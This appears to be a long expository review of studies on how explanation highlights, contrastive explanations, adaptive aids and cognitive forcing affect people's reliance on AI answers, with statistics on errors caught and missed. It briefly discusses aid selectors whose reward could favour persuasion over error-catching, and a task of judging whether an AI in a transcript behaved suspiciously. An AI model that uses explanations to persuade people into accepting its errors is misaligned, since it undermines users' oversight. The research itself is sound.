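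The studies of praise and news also give real figures for the problem in the earlier invented example, where accuracy rose but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. The table compares people's unaided judgements with those they made when they saw the AI's answer and highlights.

| | Tutors' praise | News items |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 76.3% → 85.0% | 78.1% → 91.0% |
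| Wrong AI answers accepted | 52.6% → 72.4% | 28.6% → 61.4% |
| Accuracy | 70.5% → 73.5% | 75.4% → 70.0% |

In a meta-analysis of accuracy, the first study counts as a success, with a g of roughly 0.3, and the second as a failure. But in both studies, people accepted more right answers and far more wrong ones. In the tutoring study, the share of errors they caught fell from 47% to 28% even though their accuracy rose.

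The two results differ in sign mainly because of the AI's accuracy. By the break-even condition given earlier, the change in acceptance in the tutoring study raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time. For the news items the threshold is about 72%. If the news model had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have risen by almost four points. If the tutoring AI had been right only 60% of the time, accuracy would have fallen by almost three. (People might well behave differently with a better or worse AI, so these figures show only how the arithmetic works.)

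The average effect in a meta-analysis of accuracy depends partly on how many AI errors each research team showed its participants. Some teams use a model's natural error rate, while others make half the answers wrong so that they can observe more mistakes. To find out whether highlights help people catch errors, a meta-analysis would have to pool how often people accept right and wrong answers separately, and compare highlights with a baseline that shows only the AI's confidence.

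## Highlighting the competing answer as well

A reader who looks mainly at one-answer highlights sees only reasons to accept the AI's answer. Two-answer highlights also use a second colour to mark the words that support the closest competing answer. The second colour is meant to make the reader doubt the AI's answer and read the rest of the text.

In their pilot on beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues highlighted words for the AI's answer and the competing answer in different colours. People accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, but the effect was weaker than with highlights for one answer. The researchers presume that the second colour led people to consider the alternative.

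The idea also draws on research into how people explain things to each other. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), people usually ask "Why P rather than Q?", though they often leave Q unstated. Suppose software identifies a bird as a crow. A list of the features that count towards "crow" might include its beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, but a magpie has all of these except the colour. Someone who wonders why the answer isn't "magpie" needs to know what distinguishes the two.

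### The mathematics with two labels

In a linear classifier with two labels, each word adds one term to the score, its weight times its value in the text. Positive terms support one label and negative terms the other. One-answer highlights mark the largest terms that have the same sign as the answer. Two-answer highlights also mark the largest terms with the opposite sign, which requires no extra computation. The same holds for LIME because the two labels' probabilities add up to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

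The second colour can tell a reader something that the confidence score can't. Let P be the total of the terms for "positive" and N the total, ignoring the minus signs, of the terms for "negative". If the bias is zero,

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−(P − N)))

The model's confidence depends only on the difference between P and N. A confidence of 62.7% requires a difference of 0.52, which could come from a review with P = 4.0 and N = 3.48, or from one with P = 0.6 and N = 0.08. The first review contains strong praise and strong complaints, which the reader has to weigh against each other. The second contains hardly any words that the model treats as opinions, so the reader has to look for whatever the model missed. Both reviews have the same confidence score, but shaded highlights would show the difference between them.

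However, the second colour can only mark words that the model counted against its answer, so it would do little to expose the error in the invented beer review. The model has already taken these words into account, so finding one is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Most long reviews contain a few words that support the answer and a few that count against it. At 95% confidence the difference between P and N is 2.9, so P might be 3.5 and N 0.6. If the interface marks the three strongest words on each side in equally bright colours, a review with these totals will look evenly divided, and the reader will doubt an answer that is very probably right.

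### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a word can support both the answer and its closest competing answer. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a short biography of someone who specialises in "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery" and works at a medical centre. The classifier labels it "dentist". The attributions below are invented.

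| Word | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Dentist minus surgeon | Dentist minus accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Surgery | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| Medical | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

Highlights that explain only the "dentist" label would give "Surgery" the strongest colour, because that word adds the most to the score for "dentist". But it adds even more to the score for "surgeon". If software computed highlights for each label separately, "Surgery" would appear in both colours, which would tell the reader very little.

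A contrastive attribution scores each word by the difference between its contributions to two answers. When the answers are "dentist" and "surgeon", "Oral" favours "dentist" and "Surgery" favours "surgeon", a conflict the reader would have to resolve. When they are "dentist" and "accountant", all three words favour "dentist".

The last layer of a neural classifier works in the same way. Earlier layers turn the text into a list of numbers h, and the score for each label is the sum of these numbers multiplied by that label's weights. Let u be the weights for "dentist" minus the weights for "surgeon". The model prefers "dentist" exactly when u·h is above zero. Any part of h that makes no difference to u·h adds the same amount to both scores, so Jacovi and colleagues discard it and keep only

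C(h) = (u uᵀ / uᵀu) h

They score a phrase by masking it, running the model again, and measuring the change in the probability of "dentist" as a share of the combined probability of "dentist" and "surgeon".

Leaving out the other labels makes the comparison clearer but can mislead. In the adaptive version of their task with four-option law questions, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the model's confidence so that the two most likely options added up to 100%. If a model gives its answer a probability of 40% and each of the other three options 20%, the reader sees 67% and doesn't see that the model gives the two omitted options a combined probability of 40%.

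Someone also has to choose which competing answer to highlight. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates why this choice matters with a character who drinks water because he is thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. An interface usually picks the second most likely label, so if the right answer is a third label, neither highlight colour points to it.

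Contrastive attributions can make a model's behaviour easier to follow. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied them to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. Contrastive attributions marked "dog" when comparing "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when comparing it with "walking".

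One of their methods deletes a word and compares the effect on the two candidates:

contrastive attribution = (fall in the score of "barking") − (fall in the score of "crying")

Yin and Neubig also showed people a text and two possible next words, and asked which one the model had predicted. People guessed more accurately with contrastive attributions. But guessing a model's prediction is a different skill from catching its errors, because someone can know why a classifier chose "dentist" over "surgeon" without knowing which is right.

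### When to show the second colour

Adaptive highlights use two colours only when the AI is unsure. Bansal and colleagues compare this to an assistant who admits to doubts and argues for an alternative only when there is reason to. Their procedure for the reviews had four steps:

1. The classifier produces an answer and a calibrated confidence score.
2. LIME computes an attribution for each word.
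3. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the interface marks a few short phrases that support the answer.
4. If the confidence is below the threshold, the interface also marks phrases that support the other label, in the colour of that label's button.

The researchers set the threshold at the classifier's median confidence, 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews, so that each display would appear on half of the 50 reviews. The two sets happened to divide in the same way.

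| AI's confidence | Highlights | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | One answer | 24 | 1 |
| Below the threshold | Two answers | 18 | 7 |

The second colour therefore appeared on seven of the eight errors, but also on 18 of the 42 right answers. Suppose it lowers people's acceptance of wrong answers by e points and of right answers by d. If it appeared on every review, it would raise accuracy only if 8e > 42d, so acceptance of wrong answers would have to fall more than five times as far as acceptance of right ones. With the adaptive rule, the condition is 7e > 18d, so it would have to fall only about 2.6 times as far. People still need to use the marked words to tell the seven errors from the 18 right answers, because they lose accuracy if the second colour makes them equally suspicious of all 25.

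The researchers set the threshold at the median to balance the experiment, and left finding a better one to later work. Whatever the threshold, the switch from one colour to two depends only on the confidence score, which is already on the screen. Several participants had set a similar threshold for themselves. For readers like them, the highlighted words are the only new information that adaptive highlights provide.

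### What happened on the reviews

None of these designs made people significantly more accurate. The table gives the p-values for differences in average accuracy. The law questions used short written arguments instead of highlights.

| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer against one-answer | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive against confidence alone | .31 | .28 | .87 |
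| Adaptive with hand-picked phrases against adaptive with LIME phrases | .19 | .43 | not tested |

One-answer highlights did slightly better than two-answer highlights on beer reviews, as the pilot had suggested. The signs of the test statistics imply that people with adaptive highlights were slightly less accurate than the confidence-only group on beer reviews and slightly more accurate on book reviews. With about 100 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit.

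Bansal and colleagues find one pattern more promising than the averages. On beer reviews, adaptive highlights led to better decisions than one-answer highlights when the AI was wrong, and better decisions than two-answer highlights when it was right. The effect was smaller on the other two tasks. On all three tasks, people agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers when they also saw highlights for the competing answer. The researchers call this suggestive and report no significance tests for it. Lower agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more errors, since the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews.

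The hand-picked phrases described earlier were a test of whether better highlights would help. The researcher chose one phrase for each label and could use words the classifier had given no weight. On the seven low-confidence errors in each set, participants therefore saw good evidence for the right label highlighted, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw phrases chosen by LIME.

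On beer reviews, 53% of participants found the hand-picked phrases useful, compared with 38% for adaptive highlights from LIME. On book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw hand-picked phrases found the AI's help as a whole useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The researchers did not test these differences because they had made no predictions about the ratings in advance.

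The result suggests that poorly chosen words were not the main reason adaptive highlights failed. A well-chosen phrase for the competing label can expose an error, but on the 18 low-confidence reviews that the AI got right, the researcher had also picked the most convincing phrase for the wrong label.

### Confident errors, and doubt without an answer

Bansal and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failure but tested neither. One is that adaptive highlights do nothing to reveal errors that the AI makes with high confidence. Above the threshold, a participant had to accept 24 right answers and notice one wrong one. The wrong answer looked like the right ones, with one colour, a high score and supporting phrases. A reader who had learned that a second colour signals trouble might even have trusted the wrong answer more because it had only one.

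The other possible reason is that people who doubt an answer still have to work out the right one. With two labels, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, but the second colour doesn't show which of the 25 doubtful answers are wrong. Readers have to judge each of those reviews correctly, and the highlights may not have made that easier. Finding the right answer is harder on the law questions, where rejecting one option leaves three others, and a good argument for the competing answer helps only if that answer is right.

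Bansal and colleagues also proposed software that would summarise the best evidence for every option without choosing one. People would then have no answer to anchor on, but they would probably work more slowly.

### Written cases for both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested something very close to this proposal in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each of their 80 participants judged 20 claims as true or false. Half of the claims were true, and crowd workers had written all of them to be hard to check. The task had five versions, with 16 people in each.

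In one version, participants saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. In another, they saw GPT-3.5's verdict on the claim with a short explanation. GPT-3.5 had the same passages, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. In a third, GPT-3.5 wrote one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false, and participants saw the two side by side without an overall verdict.

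| On the screen | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation, with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| A case for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the AI's verdict was wrong, a single explanation made people much worse than guessing, with an accuracy of 35%. Showing a case for each side raised their accuracy on those claims to 56% (p = .009), but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the verdict was right (p = .008). Because the verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, these figures imply a lower overall accuracy with a case for each side (about 69%) than with one explanation (about 75%). At the same rates, showing both sides would give higher overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time.

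Showing a case for each side mostly removed a bias towards the AI's verdict. People were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones with both cases as with one explanation. Their d′, the discrimination measure from signal detection theory, was 0.76 with both cases and 0.74 with one explanation, calculated from the averages in the table. It was 0.91 with the Wikipedia passages, but reading those took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for one explanation. These differences are imprecise because each version had 16 people. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage for the two cases over the passages.

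In 42% of participants' accounts of how they decided, they had compared the strength of the paragraphs arguing for and against the claim. In another 27%, both paragraphs supported the same answer, and participants accepted it. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a claim was true when the prompt had asked for reasons why it was false. It also made mistakes that a careful reader could see. One true claim stated that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The paragraph arguing against it said that Neptune has 14 moons and presented this as a contradiction.

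So part of the benefit may have come about because GPT-3.5 could not argue well for the wrong side. When its case for the wrong side was fluent, people had much less to help them tell which side was right. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history by number of wins. The case for the claim falsely attributed that ranking to Wikipedia, while the case against it correctly put him fifth, and some participants believed the wrong case. Newer models may make fewer mistakes that reveal which side is wrong.

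Visible contradictions also helped people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with prepared AI responses. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. The explanations argued for only one answer, which suggests that people can notice a visible problem without seeing a case for the other answer.

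Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026) varied the type of explanation and how certain and accurate the model was. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people did not over-rely on the AI more with explanations than without them, and they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. If that summary is right, the evidence helped people in the way Si and colleagues had hoped the opposing case would.

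### The two likeliest answers from a newer model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions with many possible answers, drawn from nine sources that included reading comprehension, graduate-level science and factual search. People saw the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, each with a brief written explanation but no highlighted words. They then gave their own answers.

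Like adaptive highlights, this help appeared only where the AI was unsure, but the researchers were much more selective. From each source, they took the 10% of questions on which GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence (20% for one source). This gave 191 questions, of which they used 122 for the final comparison. GPT-5-mini's answer, the most common one in 20 attempts, was right on 46 of these 122 and wrong on 76.

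| | People alone | With the two likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |

Highlighting the competing answer as well raised accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right (p = .006). On those it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance (p = .213, 95% interval −2.2 to +12.7). Overall accuracy was 38.3%, barely above the 37.7% that the AI scored alone.

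People adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, only 22% of those who adopted a suggestion ended up with the right answer, compared with 29% of those who rejected both. The rival suggestion therefore seldom led people to the right answer. On a two-label task, the rival is always right when the AI's answer is wrong, but on these questions often neither suggestion was right.

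This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Xu and colleagues suggest, because people were no less accurate with the suggestions than without them, even on questions the AI got wrong. The study also had no version that showed only the most likely answer, so it can't separate the effect of adding a competing answer from that of seeing any AI answer. The figures do clearly show that the suggestions helped people little on the questions where they most needed help.

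The researchers also looked at individual questions. On 15 of the 191, both suggestions were wrong, and most people with help answered incorrectly, though most people without help had answered correctly. Some of these questions needed cultural knowledge, such as picking the funniest cartoon caption. Others were tedious logic problems, on which people may have accepted a ready-made answer instead of working carefully. On 20 other questions, one suggestion was right but most people did not choose it. In several of those, the right answer was the second suggestion, and the researchers suspect that people anchored on the first and discounted the second. If so, a rival answer may need to be as prominent as the AI's first choice to have any effect, and highlighting it in a fainter colour would not be enough. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on only a handful of questions.

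The 122 questions included 17 that asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The only options were yes and no, so highlighting the two most likely answers meant showing a case for each side. People got 26 of 51 answers right without help and 35 of 51 with it. But the AI classifier was right on 14 of the 17 questions, so nearly all the gain could have come from following its answers.

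Results on the same questions also show a problem for any display that changes with the AI's confidence. Xu and colleagues measured how often a right answer from the AI had a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An uninformative score would do so 50% of the time. On a mixed sample of 191 questions, the best method reached 81%. On 306 questions about suspicious behaviour, all 39 methods they tried were close to 50%, although GPT-5-mini was right on 77% of the questions. With these scores, adaptive highlights would show the second colour about as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

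## Choosing highlights for each case and reader

Highlights that adapt to the AI's confidence can work only if that confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have also built displays that adapt to the reader, by learning which aids help a particular person or by fading highlighted words that readers consider irrelevant. Some interfaces withhold help until the reader has done part of the work.

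### Learning which aids to show

In the 2019 quiz bowl experiment, software picked each player's aids more or less at random. For the 2022 study, Feng and Boyd-Graber built a selector, a program that picks aids for each player and question and learns from the results. They treated this as a contextual bandit problem, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of machines has to spend some coins finding out which one pays best, then use the rest on that machine. In the contextual version, the gambler also has relevant information before each choice, as the selector has facts about the question and the player.

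The AI was a classifier based on BERT, and it revised its guess after every four words of the question. Its guess was always on the screen, and the selector could add five aids:

- a list of the AI's five likeliest answers, with confidence scores
- evidence, meaning the four most similar questions in the AI's training data
- highlights on the question words with the highest attributions
- highlights on the same words in the evidence
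- an "autopilot", which coloured the guess red to advise answering now and grey to advise waiting

The selector could combine the evidence and the two kinds of highlight in five ways, and it could turn the list and the autopilot on or off separately, which gave 20 combinations. It chose one at the start of each question and kept it to the end, so it could not remove an aid when the AI changed its guess halfway through.

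To compare the combinations, the selector used a model that predicted how well the player would do on the question with each one. The model's inputs were BERT's numerical representation of the question and 14 other features. These included the AI's confidence, whether its leading guesses had kept their rank, the player's accuracy and score, when the player usually answered, and how much of the text the highlights covered.

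The reward was a score called expected wins, which estimates how likely an answer is to beat an opponent. A right answer halfway through a question earned 0.3 and a right answer at the end earned 0.05. A wrong answer earned nothing.

The selector also had to balance combinations that had worked against ones it knew little about. It used an algorithm called LinUCB, which in its standard form gives each option the score

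score = wᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

x is the list of features and w is the list of learned weights, so wᵀx is the predicted reward. The matrix A starts as the identity matrix and gains xxᵀ each time the software tries the option. The square root is large when the software has tried the option on few similar cases, and α sets how much this uncertainty counts. The software picks the option with the highest score. After each question, it adds the reward times x to that option's running total b and sets w = A⁻¹b.

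The arithmetic is easier to follow if x is just the number 1. An option that the software has shown n times, for a total reward of T, then scores T/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1). Suppose α is 0.6. The software has shown highlights on eight questions for a total reward of 1.8, and evidence on three questions for a total of 0.6. Highlights score 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 and evidence scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45, so the software shows evidence, although highlights have earned more per question. If the player then answers wrongly, evidence drops to 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39, and the next question comes with highlights. (These figures are invented.)

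According to the preprint by Feng and Boyd-Graber, the model that predicts a player's reward kept fixed parameters during the games. It received new information about the player only through its features, such as an updated accuracy, while LinUCB trained a separate selector for each player.

### Results for crowd workers and experts

Twenty crowd workers each played 60 questions alone. Twenty experts from online trivia forums played 144 questions against one another in three rooms, and after each round the best fifth of a room moved up and the worst fifth moved down. Some players had the selector. Others had every aid on every question, only the autopilot, or a random combination that changed from question to question. One group of crowd workers had no aids but still saw the AI's guess. The experts had no such group because the researchers had promised them explanations. The researchers also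 let the AI play alone, following the autopilot's advice.

In both experiments, people with the selector scored more expected wins than any other group of people. Experts with the selector also beat the AI playing alone, and their lead over experts with every aid grew as the games went on. Crowd workers benefited less from the selector. Aids raised their scores from far below the AI's to about the same level, but those with the selector were only slightly ahead of those who saw every aid.

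These rankings are based on very few people. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests, and if they divided the players evenly, each group of crowd workers had four members and each group of experts had five. One unusually strong player could have put a group in first place.

The selector also took time to learn. With the experts, it at first favored the list of alternatives, possibly because that aid was the easiest to understand, and it settled on question highlights only after about 60 questions. The crowd workers' games ended at that point, which may be why the selector helped them less. A reader who handles 50 reviews in a session would probably finish before such a selector had learned much.

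### Did the selector help players catch wrong guesses?

Feng and Boyd-Graber report expected wins but do not separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. They argue that players were not simply copying the AI, because players who had only the autopilot scored below the AI playing alone, and copying it every time would have matched its score. They conclude that varied, selective aids helped players decide when to follow the AI and when to use their own knowledge.

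That argument is weak because we can't infer much about the groups with other aids from what the autopilot groups did. The experts' result is better evidence because they beat the AI, so they must have contributed some knowledge or better timing. The crowd workers only matched the AI, which they could have done by accepting its guesses more often.

The reward also did little to steer the selector toward helping players catch errors, because expected wins, unlike the game's own scoring, subtract nothing for a wrong answer. Suppose a player sees the AI's guess halfway through a question and would certainly know the answer by the end. Waiting gives a reward of 0.05, while accepting the guess gives 0.3 if it is right, so accepting has the higher expected reward whenever the guess has more than a one in six chance of being right.

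Suppose that half of the AI's halfway guesses are right, and an aid raises acceptance of the right ones by d points and of the wrong ones by e. Each extra right guess accepted gains 0.25 and each extra wrong one loses 0.05, so the aid raises the reward as long as e is less than five times d. A selector with this reward could therefore learn to show aids that make players catch fewer errors, though it is unknown whether it did. In their preprint's ethics note, Feng and Boyd-Graber concede that such explanations could equally well be called persuasion or even deception, because the model and the explanation method work together to get the player to agree.

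A reward that subtracts points when the person accepts an AI error would remove this incentive. But the selector would still need feedback soon after each decision on whether the person was right. Quiz bowl provides this feedback immediately, which content moderation usually doesn't.

### Fading the words that readers find irrelevant

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one kind of highlight throughout but varied which words stood out. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was a version of BERT trained on 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right on 85.2% of unseen reviews. LIME picked the ten words with the highest attributions in each review. The interface showed words that counted towards "positive" in blue and words that counted towards "negative" in red, whichever answer the AI gave.

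In the first experiment, some participants started by giving feedback on ten sample reviews. The researchers chose these reviews because their important words appear in many others. One group typed the words they thought mattered. Another saw the AI's highlighted words and agreed or disagreed with each. Software then used each person's answers to train a small classifier that predicted which words that person would find relevant. The classifier represented each word as a standard list of 100 numbers that reflects how people use it, so it could also make predictions about words the person had never rated. On new reviews, the interface turned a highlight grey if the classifier predicted that the reader would find the word irrelevant.

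People who reacted to the AI's highlights approved 51.9 different words on average, while people who typed their own words listed 11.1, most of them positive. The classifiers trained on typed words therefore greyed out "best" and "like", which matter a great deal in a review.

This experiment with 118 people produced no significant improvement in decisions (p = .09 for accuracy and p = .06 for over-reliance). If anything, the group that typed its own words did worst. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes were concentrated on two of them.

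In the second experiment, with 161 people, readers no longer had to give their own views. A single classifier was trained on the majority opinion of the earlier participants who had reacted to highlights. Half of the participants judged the same 20 reviews as before, and each person in the other half judged a different random set. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews in every set.

| Highlights | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
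|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words in colour | 93.6% | 44.4% | 74.6% |
| Irrelevant words in grey | 95.1% | 31.5% | 81.8% |

(The figures for right answers are calculated from the others.) Both the fall in over-reliance and the rise in accuracy were significant (p < .05). People caught 13 percentage points more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its right answers. Few highlight designs have done this. Sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from 1.66 to 2.14. At the AI's natural accuracy of 85.2%, the same acceptance rates would raise people's accuracy from about 88% to 91%.

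On the fixed set of 20 reviews, the grey highlights again made no significant difference, and accuracy was slightly lower with them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the choice of reviews. That is plausible, since the fixed set contained only ten errors, while the random sets drew on all of the roughly 74 errors the AI made on 500 test reviews. Still, the benefit appeared in only one of two samples, with about 40 people in each group, and needs to be replicated.

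A bigger limitation is that the comparison group saw the AI's answer with every highlight in colour, and the study had no confidence-only baseline. If showing every highlight led people to accept more wrong answers, as it did on beer reviews, fading some of them may only have undone part of that harm.

### Whether the filter hides errors

Lai and colleagues found signs that filtering highlights to match what readers expect helps reveal the AI's mistakes, though it could also hide oddities that would expose them. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the coloured words supported the correct label before filtering and 43.5% afterwards. In one positive review that the AI had called negative, it had counted "this" and "to" as negative. Greying out such words removes some of the apparent support for the wrong label, but most of the words still coloured after filtering supported that label.

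The filter can remove highlights but not add them. In the invented beer review, "wonderful" and "beautiful" would stay highlighted, while "I poured it out" would remain unmarked. Filtering therefore doesn't help people catch errors in which a model responds to sensible words but misses the decisive ones.

A relevance filter could do harm when senseless words are the best warning of an error. It would grey out "Posting", the header word that revealed the flaw in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier. Lai and colleagues chose to grey words rather than remove them so that readers could still see which words had influenced the model, and they suggest that a grey word may alert readers to a gap between the model's reasoning and their own. They did not test whether anyone read the grey words that way, or compare greying words with hiding them. For people who debug models, they propose the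 reverse filter, which emphasises words a person would find surprising.

The approach also needs people who know which words matter. Almost anyone can say which words reveal an opinion of a film, but laypeople might grey out the key term in a legal claim. Lai and colleagues suggest asking specialists in such cases.

People who rated words themselves found the whole task more mentally demanding, but they also found the AI more useful. When the opinions came from the panel, neither workload nor usefulness changed, and the time people took hardly differed (p = .76). In both experiments, people with filtered highlights felt they understood the AI better, even on the fixed set, where their decisions were no better. This feeling is therefore a poor sign that someone can catch the AI's errors.

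### An answer before the AI's

To reduce anchoring, Bansal and colleagues suggested asking readers for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. One of them asked people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In an experiment with 199 people, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two ordinary ways of showing explanations.

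Vasconcelos notes that the forcing designs also reduced reliance on the AI's correct predictions, a drawback that matters more when the AI is more accurate. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) note in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that participants liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

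Spillner and colleagues ran an answer-first experiment using tables of data instead of texts. The 283 people in their analysis each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then confirmed or changed their choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw the same kind of attributions as coloured highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as written text.

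People were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards, just below the AI's 73%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. So people who had started with the right answer gave it up about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and committing to an answer first only partly protected them from the AI's mistakes.

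| Explanation | Time spent after the suggestion appeared | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times as high (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times as high |
| Written text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times as high |

All figures are relative to the group without explanations. The estimates for switching are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2 to 22 for the text. With the text, people with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). The highlights took the least extra time and led to the fewest switches.

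When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they spent about half as long on its suggestion and changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases. Asking people to answer first can therefore do little about errors they share with the AI. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it. They concede that they hid it too well, but the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that task, so people also had little reason to read the explanation.

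This analysis excluded people who saw the suggestion from the start. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to an AI after making a first choice, but not how many more errors they catch because of it. People who had thought longer about their first choice were also less likely to switch. Spillner and colleagues point out that this could make them reject good advice as well as bad.

### Part of an explanation

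Another way to hold help back is to explain only part of a suggestion, so that the person has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

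In both tasks, a person can check a solution step by step, by adding up the remaining links of a path or rereading the rest of a sentence. When fewer words are marked in a review, nothing in the display shows that evidence is missing, so the reader has no comparable task. Carton and colleagues' partial highlights on Wikipedia comments did no better than the full ones. Partial highlights might work better if the interface showed that some had been left out.

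It is also unclear how long these effects last. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar prompts within single sessions. A moderator who has to answer first on every post, every day, may learn to click through that step as quickly as any other.
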